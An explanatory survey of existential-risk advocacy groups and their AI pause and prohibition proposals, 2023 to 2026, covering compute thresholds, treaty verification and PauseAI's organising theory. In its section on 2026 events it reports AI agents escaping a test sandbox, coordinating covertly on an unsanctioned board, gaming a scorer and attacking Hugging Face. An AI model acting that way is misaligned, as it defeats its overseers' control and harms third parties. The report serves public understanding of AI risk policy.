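# Existential-risk advocacy organisations and AI policy campaigns, 2023 to 2026

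## What is an existential-risk advocacy organisation, and where did these groups come from?

An existential-risk advocacy organisation is a group outside government and the AI companies that campaigns for policy changes because its members think advanced AI could wipe out humanity or leave it permanently unable to control its own future. PauseAI organises volunteers and street protests. ControlAI lobbies legislators. The Future of Life Institute became known for its open letters, and the Midas Project compares what AI companies do with what they promised. The Center for Existential Safety is a smaller group of the same kind.

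The phrase "existential risk" is older than most of these groups. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom coined it for threats that would either end intelligent life on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. *Existential Advocacy* (2024), Bliss's study of the movement's lawyers, reports that researchers in the field Bostrom helped to start mostly regard AI as the largest such threat, ahead of engineered pandemics and far ahead of nuclear war or climate change. ControlAI says on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, that AI poses an extinction risk on a par with nuclear war and that a ban on developing superintelligence can prevent it.

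### The argument for urgency

The reasoning behind the campaigns goes roughly like this:

1. The leading companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all mental tasks. Their current products are frontier AI: the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. (People also use the term for the companies themselves, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.)
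2. Progress could speed up abruptly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If that loop runs with little human involvement, people may lose the ability to supervise it.
3. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably do what people want. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), conceded in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for solving this, in a post that International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes.
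4. Failure would be final. A system that outthinks people and has different aims could acquire money, computers and influence, and stop anyone from switching it off. Bostrom's point is that trial and error cannot work when the first error leaves nobody to learn from it.
5. Competition keeps the companies from holding back, because each fears that a less careful rival will get there first. Restraint therefore has to come from law and, since a catastrophe that began in one country would not stay there, eventually from international agreement.

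The companies' answer is the safety framework, a published document that sets out how a developer assesses severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. Campaigners object that the developer writes the document, judges its own compliance and can change the terms. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards fell short, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

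Estimates of the likelihood of existential catastrophe differ by more than a factor of ten, and none is a measurement. Bliss collects several. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten over the next century, but concedes that such numbers are highly speculative. William MacAskill, a philosopher of the same school, suggests that the risk from all causes is probably below 1%. In a survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. Hubinger's personal estimate is above 10% within a decade.

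None of the advocates Bliss met claimed that the world was highly likely to end soon. They reasoned that even a modest probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss of everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later, gives a larger expected loss than most other problems. The argument requires only that the probability be more than negligible, a much weaker claim than Ord's figure and one that a good number of the people building the technology accept. Readers who doubt the probability used can still fairly doubt the expected loss calculated from it.

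### Neighbours and blurred edges

These groups differ from three related kinds of organisation. Research institutes, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, share their concern but mainly produce analysis. Company policy teams also lobby on AI safety, sometimes for regulation, but they answer to employers with products to sell. Other organisations work mainly on harms that AI already causes.

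The difference with that last set is partly a dispute over which harms deserve more attention. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says that since its first safety policy Anthropic has worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from existing systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have already used the company's Claude chatbot in fraud schemes. Critics make the same complaint about the advocacy groups. Khlaaf and the campaigners agree, however, that a company's safety promises are weak protection. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to American AI politics, lists "AI Safety" and "AI Ethics" as separate factions, along with two populist factions, one on the left and one on the right.

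In practice, the boundaries of this category have blurred, and they blurred faster in 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does technical research, is also collecting signatures for a mass campaign fronted by online video creators. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for a global slowdown through international agreements, and the Center has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The campaign's public message covers loss of control as well as scams, deepfakes and artists competing with copies of themselves.

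Coalitions also mix the camps. In March, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. In November, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing new models. One plaintiff, Heat Initiative, spoke about chatbots that had pushed children towards suicide, while the lawyer for all four spoke about products that could "exterminate the human race", as Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* reported. The case is hard to place in either camp. Existential-risk groups still differ in their reason for campaigning, which would remain even if every present harm were fixed.

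### From persuading elites to campaigning in public

The existential-risk movement grew over two decades out of academic work at Oxford. For most of its history it did not campaign, and its members spoke to other academics, staff at AI laboratories, philanthropists and officials. The number of nonprofits grew, and students set up existential-risk initiatives at Stanford, Cambridge, Harvard and MIT. Legal work came late, with students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School founding the Legal Priorities Project in 2020. Bliss describes it as the only legal organisation in the world with this focus at the time he wrote.

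Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, gives the closest view of how these people worked. He did an ethnography of the Legal Priorities Project, mostly by sitting in on video calls, but he also visited Oxford, London, Geneva, Washington and Cambridge, Massachusetts. He interviewed 53 people from more than two dozen organisations across the field and systematically reviewed the movement's online material.

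He found that the advocates used a method he calls the "priorities methodology", which they took from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. They began with a moral aim, such as improving human well-being, and chose a cause by asking how important, neglected and tractable it was. They then compared possible strategies by expected value. In keeping with this method, colleagues in the office welcomed dissent, stated their uncertainty and distrusted strong emotion as a guide.

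That culture left little room for mass politics. Bliss reports that the advocates knew public support had helped other legal movements, but they tended to worry that "going broad" would compromise their method and politicise the issue. He observes that their habits were almost the opposite of what scholars think a broad movement needs: a simple, emotive account of who is doing wrong and what must change.

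Quiet persuasion may have contributed to several government actions. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires federal agencies to assess existential risk. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, acknowledged existential risk from AI in May 2023, and Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute. Bliss credits the advocates with a leading role in many such efforts, but he withholds the details of most projects to protect confidentiality, so readers cannot check how much the advocates contributed. He also depended on the Legal Priorities Project for access, and he dismisses press criticism of the movement as shallow and inaccurate. His study is good evidence of how one deliberative, lawyerly part of the field thought. It is weaker evidence of influence, and it provides little information about groups that organise protests.

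Bliss's interviewees described a weakness in the elite approach. Lawmakers who heard about existential risk would ask how they could think about it with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". A politician can accept the whole argument and still do nothing if no voter raises the issue.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave voters a reason to talk about AI. By April 2023, 46% of American adults in a YouGov poll said they were somewhat or very concerned that AI might end the human race. That spring, famous researchers signed two open letters expressing the same worry, and some donors were willing to pay for campaigns aimed at the public. New groups formed quickly, including PauseAI and ControlAI in 2023 and the Midas Project in 2024. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, had to adapt. These groups assumed that AI policy would become ordinary politics, which the lawyers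 had tried to avoid.

AI safety apparently has not become a partisan issue among voters, though the older advocates feared it would. Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development, and the share among Republicans is almost as high, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Wiblin advocates strong action, and people can endorse a trade-off in a poll without having to make it. Still, such close agreement across parties is unusual in American politics. By May 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter was reporting in *AISN #73* that AI safety had entered the political mainstream.

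### The events of 2026

The next developments came mainly from AI companies' own tests, not from campaigns. From 11 to 13 July, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic announced that its models had also gained access to real organisations' systems during tests. PBS reported that both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards.

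For the campaigners, this was the first large public example of the control problem they describe. The example is only partial, because METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be working out how the test's scorer operated, and nothing suggests that they sought lasting power. But they did evade network restrictions, coordinate out of sight and attack a third party without being told to. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered the escapes alongside a new open letter on controlling the pace of AI development and a wave of protests against data centres.

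Late on 8 September, US time, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He particularly feared recursive self-improvement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). The post had passed 115 million views when he told a reporter that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That timing makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing for his employer.

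Coxon's evidence is strongest on what researchers privately believe, and his former colleagues backed him on this. Hubinger replied that he was correct. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called the thread "very worth reading" and added, in a post that LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reproduces, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Coxon had less evidence about Anthropic's conduct. He had worked there for only four months, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to win would do later. He also said that current models pose no risk of extinction. The remedies he suggested included a temporary ban on improving what models can do, which is close to what PauseAI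 had been demanding for three years.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic had raised the idea of a collective slowdown in June, according to the archive of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, but this time rivals agreed publicly. The proposal still fell well short of a pause, and the only firm promise concerned evaluators.

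By 14 September, President Trump had rejected guardrails on AI, saying the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. At the end of the month he signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies on internal controls and outside auditors. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control, and assigned one official to set up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

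The midterm elections of 3 November changed Congress more than they changed the president's position. Candidates who favoured AI regulation did well, and 56% of voters in one poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) caution in *AISN #85* that larger shares named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living, and that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. By late November, PauseAI's British branch had again brought hundreds of people onto the streets of London (Yeni Şafak, *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*).

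As of December 2026, the groups face an incoming Congress with at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Wiblin's count. Some Republican senators also want action on AI. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

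## What do the groups ask for?

The groups that hope to influence the new Congress want very different things from it. Some would be fairly content if AI companies kept the promises they have already made, while others want a treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligence.

### From kept promises to a prohibition

The mildest demand is that each company publish a safety framework and follow it. The Midas Project relies on these frameworks in its watchdog work, because it can only check promises that a company has written down. ControlAI decided early that the frameworks were not enough. Writing on its behalf in *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) objected that they treat frontier AI as "safe until proven otherwise", whereas companies in other high-risk industries have to show that a project is safe before starting it. They also pointed out that a company could break its own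 framework if it judged a competitor too dangerous.

A stronger demand is for independent audits and for reports to government when something goes wrong. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, comes close to this position by promoting ways to "measure and improve the safety, security, and trustworthiness of AI systems". It also wants the United States to lead in making AI chips, which would be hard to reconcile with a halt. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes four ways to check on a developer: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, mechanisms built into the hardware, and protection for whistleblowers.

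Binding rules would legally require developers to prove that the most powerful models are safe before building them. Miotti and Wasil wanted companies to present "affirmative evidence of safety" before going ahead with projects above a certain size. In November 2026, protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices asked for a narrower rule. Their signs read "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement), according to Africanews' *US* (2026).

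Under a conditional pause, each company stops if the others do. PauseAI has asked for this as a first step. In February, its marchers in London called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to support a pause in principle. PauseAI (2026) says Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has done so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by late July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws told the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). Pacing is a weaker demand than a pause, because companies could satisfy it by slowing down without stopping.

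The Existential Risk Observatory, a small European nonprofit, proposes a treaty to halt AI development if it becomes too dangerous. Its *New AI safety treaty paper out* explains that governments would agree in advance to stop once their AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable. The halt would not depend on what competitors did.

PauseAI's central demand is a pause by treaty. PauseAI (2025) asks governments to "implement a temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems", to last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. In *Maxime Fournes's Shortform*, Fournes suggests asking Britain to convene a treaty summit and asking Trump to negotiate with Xi Jinping, for which Trump "might get a Nobel Peace Prize".

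The most drastic demand is a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI supports one, and bills to that effect exist in Britain and the United States. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wrote that governments "need to act now" and should not wait for another warning shot. The Future of Life Institute reached the same position in stages. In March 2023, its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the institute's 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it.

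Eliezer Yudkowsky had wanted more from the start and refused to sign the 2023 letter, writing in TIME that it was "asking for too little to solve" the problem. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has studied the risks of superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. The prohibition campaign drew its argument and several of its placards from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, whoever built it. Its reasoning is that training produces a model's behaviour automatically, so no engineer can set the model's goals or reliably predict how it will act in unfamiliar situations.

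Stop the AI Race, a protest movement, also demands a treaty banning superintelligence. It held rallies in about 20 cities on the Saturday before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. About 150 people attended the San Francisco rally, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*.

| Group | Demand | Addressee | Main tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | Companies publish safety commitments and keep them | Companies | Watchdog reports |
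| CAIS Action Fund | Better safety measurement, secure chips, action against malicious use | US policymakers | Meetings and policy advice |
| Existential Risk Observatory | A treaty that triggers a pause when risks become unacceptable | Treaty partners | Treaty proposals |
| PauseAI | A pause by treaty, with support from company heads as a first step | Treaty partners, chiefly the US and China; companies | Protests and volunteer lobbying |
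| Future of Life Institute | Prohibition until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents | Governments | Open letters |
| ControlAI | Prohibition | Legislatures | Briefings and messages from constituents |
| Stop the AI Race | Prohibition by treaty | The US and China | Marches |
| MIRI | Prohibition by treaty | The US and China, then all other states | A book and a draft agreement |

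A pause would halt the training of any general-purpose model above a set level, while a prohibition would forbid only superintelligence and let companies keep improving everything short of it. The difference shrinks when a prohibition is written into law, because officials need a limit they can measure before a model is trained. ControlAI describes superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", which no inspector can test for before the model exists. MIRI chose to limit computing power, and set the limit so low that its prohibition would halt more training than PauseAI's pause.

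### How a pause would work

Ideally a treaty would limit what models can do, but developers find that out only after training a model, and MIRI argues that by then it may be impossible to contain. A treaty could instead limit the computing used for training, which developers can estimate before they start. Computing is usually measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and training a frontier model takes more than 10²⁵ of them.

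Computing also depends on hardware that is hard to hide. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which cost about $30,000 each in 2025 and need a data centre's power and cooling. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, whose most advanced machines weigh 200 tons each. A country would probably need more than a decade to build its own supply chain, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

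PauseAI's proposal would forbid the training of a general model that exceeds any one of three thresholds unless its developer can guarantee safety. The October 2024 version (PauseAI, 2024) set them at a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), 10²⁵ FLOP, and abilities that the developer expects to exceed GPT-4's. The February 2025 version replaced the comparison with GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Narrow systems, such as software that recognises cancer in medical images, would stay lawful. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve new releases. It would also license training above a lower threshold, for which PauseAI suggests a billion parameters. This would require licences for many modest research models.

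MIRI's plan is much more detailed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the United States and China to sign first and other countries to join later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through its fifteen articles. The main limits are these:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
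- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from its main body of data.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval and has to accept monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

People could keep using existing models, and narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and industrial automation would remain lawful. Some research would become unlawful, because the draft restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on more efficient AI chips, and on training spread over many locations, which would be harder to detect.

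MIRI's proposed ceiling on training compute is a tenth of PauseAI's. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models fairly close to the frontier, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so PauseAI's limit would have allowed them but MIRI's would not. By one estimate, about 30 models had passed PauseAI's limit by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Existing laws start no lower than that limit. As a reader pointed out to MIRI, the European Union's AI Act applies its stricter duties from 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 counts a model as frontier only from 10²⁶. Those laws also impose duties on developers rather than prohibiting training.

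MIRI's staff describe their ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP as a guess, and as a gamble that this is too little computing to create superintelligence. Nobody knows how much it would take. They defend the low figure by comparing the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. This is a reasonable case for caution, but it cannot show that the difference in safety between 10²³ and 10²⁴ is large enough to matter, or that 10²⁵ is too dangerous.

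PauseAI gives an unranked list of verification methods: tracking chips, inspecting data centres and chip factories, monitoring electricity use and financial flows, and rewarding whistleblowers. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a technical body would track chips, monitor training and stop any run it found alarming. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each monitored run. Since neither government would trust the other, each would also use its own intelligence services, and any member could demand an inspection at short notice. Checks on research would include interviews with the few thousand or tens of thousands of people who have the relevant skills. Penalties would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could mount narrow cyber or military operations against a facility where people are trying to build superintelligence.

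Neither plan has an end date. PauseAI would lift the pause once developers can build such systems safely and democratic institutions can control them, though it accepts that this may never happen. PauseAI's *AI not just coming for your job* adds that developers should have to prove their case to independent evaluators. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for resuming development: a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, expert agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to continue the work. They think the halt could last decades.

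### Would it hold?

**One objection is that a rival would carry on.** When AI company employees published their petition in July, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky had nearly the opposite complaint about the company heads who had signed: "They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports both remarks, and the suspicion that large companies use safety letters to protect their market position. Zack Davis, a former software engineer protesting in San Francisco, had an answer to Sinofsky's point. According to Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*, he said that if Anthropic alone slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if the United States alone slows down, China does.

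Catalini's question is a serious problem for a pause that covers only American companies, or a prohibition in one country's law. It matters much less for audits or published frameworks, which slow a company only a little. MIRI's own estimate supports him. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. PauseAI is less consistent. Its proposal says that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", but its *Mitigating pause failures* warns that if one country pauses, a less cooperative one may be the first to build AGI, meaning AI that matches humans at most mental tasks.

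A treaty would solve that problem if the right countries signed it. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that had tried to create a neutral international body for attributing cyberattacks, doubts that they would. Its *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that "knowing what needs to be done is not the obstacle" and that the hard part is getting rival states to commit, especially when they must share data and perhaps give up an advantage. MIRI admits that the political will does not exist but replies that it can appear suddenly after a crisis. It proposes smaller steps first, including a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure and a secure channel between officials.

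Some of this has begun. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for urgent AI incidents. In November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement limits AI training. At the same summit, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States would not allow "globalist" AI regulation, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported. In late 2026, Washington seems to be the more immediate obstacle to a treaty, though Xi's call committed him to nothing and no one has tested whether he would admit inspectors.

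**Inspectors could not detect covert training.** This objection grows stronger as the limit falls. MIRI acknowledges that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ on 1,000 chips. Otto and Koopmanschap suggest in *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026) that every such policy may have a breakdown point, below which training runs are too small to police. PauseAI's higher limit is therefore easier to enforce, but MIRI's gives more protection if people obey it.

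MIRI's staff concede that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. They calculate that a cluster of that size would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that someone might notice. But it would reach their lower limits much sooner, passing the monitoring threshold in about a week and the post-training limit in about ten weeks. The post-training limit matters because a cheat could start from a capable model that is already public. *AI breakout time* proposes controlling the supply of new chips through companies such as ASML, arguing that a $400 million purchase is easier to trace than a $40,000 one, but accepts that chips already in circulation would need monitoring too. MIRI therefore wants intelligence agencies and police to find the existing chips.

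**Better algorithms would weaken the limit.** Scher and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year, and that some single inventions have saved as much as two years of ordinary progress. At that rate, a developer who stayed within PauseAI's 10²⁵ limit in late 2026 could match a model that needed about nine times as much computing in late 2024. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil proposed a cap of 10²⁴, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which Miotti co-wrote, provides for lowering the thresholds over time to account for better algorithms.

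Lowering the limits on computing power only works for a while. If training methods kept getting more efficient, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. MIRI thinks that monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible, so its draft restricts research. PauseAI reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning, and suggests that governments may later have to limit the publication of efficient training methods. Restricting research is probably the hardest to defend of the burdens that a pause would place on people outside the AI companies. According to the summary of *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), one of MIRI's own researchers has acknowledged that it is difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Officials enforcing the restriction would have to make that judgement all the time.

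A training limit also does not cover gains from running a finished model for longer. Tan made this objection to PauseAI, whose plan dates from a period when progress came mainly from larger training runs. MIRI's separate limit on post-training covers part of the gap. For the rest, its staff say that a halt must begin before anyone trains a dangerous model, because controlling how people use one would be much more intrusive. The attack on Hugging Face in July involved models that OpenAI had already trained, so a limit on new training would not have restricted them. As governments delay, more of the danger comes from models that such a treaty would leave in use.

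That is also the main argument against the Existential Risk Observatory's condition. Waiting for evidence of unacceptable risk avoids an unnecessary halt, but it relies on tests detecting danger in time, and testers cannot yet guarantee that they will.

**A pause would end in a sudden catch-up.** Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, has warned of a hardware overhang, in which chips keep improving during a pause and developers could make an abrupt leap when it ends. This objection is strongest against a pause with a fixed end, like the six months in the 2023 letter. It is weaker against a halt that lasts until alignment is solved, since a leap would then be less dangerous, but a treaty could collapse before that point. MIRI's restrictions on chip research would make the possible leap smaller. So would the limits on hardware advances that PauseAI suggests, although PauseAI's stated reason for them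 is that people could one day train a superintelligence on consumer hardware. Both plans would leave a large stock of chips in place. Scher and colleagues admit that a country that broke the agreement might therefore move quickly, and that dismantling the chips and their supply chain could delay it by a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

**A pause would delay the benefits of AI.** A commenter on *Is pausing AI possible?* argued that this would most hurt the countries that stand to gain most from AI, often poorer ones. PauseAI answers that it would ban only the largest general models. That would protect narrow medical tools, but not the discoveries a more capable general model might have made. Scher and colleagues concede this loss, as well as costs to industry and financial markets and some new opportunities for authoritarian governments.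 They argue that the present course also carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could leave ten people or fewer in control of superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues justify the drawbacks of a halt with an expected-loss argument, and treat even a 10% chance of extinction as reason enough for one. Someone who puts the chance nearer to 1%, or expects covert projects to continue despite a halt, has much less reason to agree, but could still support audits and binding rules.

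## How does PauseAI try to build a constituency for a pause?

PauseAI tries to build a base of voters who raise AI with their politicians, which Bliss's lawyers lacked. Joep Meindertsma founded it in 2023 as a server on the chat platform Discord. Its early volunteers, most of whom had no campaigning experience, handed out flyers and wrote to officials in their own countries. Meindertsma now sits on the board, and Maxime Fournes is chief executive. Fournes spent about ten years in deep learning and then two as an unpaid organiser. A small paid team has taken over from a leadership group of around twenty people.

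PauseAI says it did all its work up to mid-2026 on less than $600,000. Matilda da Rui and Fournes give that figure in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal to donors. By mid-2026, PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. The national groups run their own campaigns under a shared charter, while the global team manages the message, the brand and joint campaigns.

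PauseAI US is a separate organisation that works with the federation only informally. Holly Elmore leads it, and it has two other employees. In 2024 she called her group's methods "actually very moderate" in a Wired interview excerpted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* She is harsher towards individuals. In the comments under da Rui and Fournes's post, a colleague defended her practice of telling people who join AI companies that they are doing something morally wrong. Another commenter objected that the public does not distinguish between two organisations with the same name, so each bears the consequences of what the other does.

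### Why a convinced politician does nothing

Da Rui and Fournes explain their theory with an imagined meeting in which an expert from ControlAI briefs a member of the European Parliament (MEP). By the end, the MEP more or less believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic. She then considers that acting on this would mean spending political capital, opposing an industry her own government is courting, and acting before colleagues who would rather wait. Her constituents write to her about other things, and she tells herself that if AI really mattered, she would be hearing about it from them.

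If many of her constituents have been raising AI for six months, and she expects them to remember it at the next election, she can act on the same briefing and defend that decision to colleagues. Such voters are a constituency, meaning people who care enough about an issue that politicians can see and count them and are afraid to forget them. A visible movement also shows a nervous politician that she would not be acting alone. Fournes, who once worked in quantitative finance, compares her with a fund manager, who keeps clients after losing money along with everyone else but goes broke after losing it alone.

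Da Rui and Fournes, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, hold that politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Ordinary supporters can show most of these by sending many letters with a consistent message, even if the letters are not well argued. Experienced volunteers show worthiness by meeting politicians in person, and groups such as ControlAI and MIRI make the detailed case. PauseAI takes this division of labour from the activist Bill Moyer's model of four movement roles.

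The last step depends on timing. A single event can bring in far more people than a movement normally has, and for a short time a policy that seemed impossible becomes achievable. Only a movement that already exists can use that window. Da Rui and Fournes therefore list five conditions for an international pause:

1. Public support is visible enough that leaders gain politically by signing.
2. Enough of the elite agrees that pausing is the responsible course.
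3. Several major powers want a pause strongly enough to make staying out unattractive.
4. A technical and legal framework is ready to use.
5. Someone can turn a triggering event into political action.

PauseAI claims to help supply the first, third and fifth, and leaves the rest mainly to experts and policy organisations. Its claim about the third is the hardest to believe. A treaty needs the United States and China, but the federation has no branch in China, and a separate organisation, PauseAI US, does the work in the United States. One commenter gave this as the main reason for not donating. An Australian organiser replied that countries with ties to both powers can press them to negotiate. The commenter guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it began with American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the ratio.

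The real meeting behind the imagined one is weak evidence for the theory. At PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position and asked for more public support. The summary of the same post describes her as an MEP who "could not act without public support", which is a stronger claim. Asking campaigners to find more support can also be a polite way to decline.

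A small episode from Australia fits the theory better. A PauseAI volunteer meeting a politician's staffer for the first time was told that no constituent had ever raised AI, although surveys had found that about four-fifths of people were worried about its negative effects. The volunteer left confused and demoralised, and later concluded that people who worry about AI don't necessarily contact their politicians about it.

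Governments sometimes act without such pressure. A commenter pointed to the American government's ban on Fable, an Anthropic model, which no visible constituency had demanded. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say politicians never act without one. He argued more narrowly that a lasting international pause needs an organised counterweight because it would hurt a powerful industry and frustrate governments that want to lead in AI. He added that when one administration acts overnight, another can reverse the decision just as quickly. The distinction is fair, but it makes ordinary cases of AI regulation weak evidence for or against his theory.

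*Go Mobilize*, an essay on what protests against genetically modified crops imply for pausing AI, offers some historical support for the idea of a triggering event. It argues that such events shifted public opinion rapidly and were crucial to Europe's turn towards regulation. Small protests also won outsized press coverage. The essay names a lack of political allies as the main obstacle to AI protests. However, European governments could restrict modified crops at home without first persuading a rival power to do the same.

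### Marches, conferences and emails

In late February 2026, PauseAI marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind with Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, including a discussion afterwards. Only a few dozen people had come to a PauseAI protest the previous summer, and a handful to its first in May 2023. PauseAI calls the February march the largest AI safety protest up to then.

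Joseph Miller, who suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run PauseAI UK, estimated that attendance had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the November march would have drawn more than 700 people. Yeni Şafak reported "hundreds", which is too vague to show whether attendance had grown. Miller had already accepted that the seven-month figure was rough. The February crowd was hard to count, half of it had come with Pull the Plug, and an earlier protest had been smaller because he had put less work into it.

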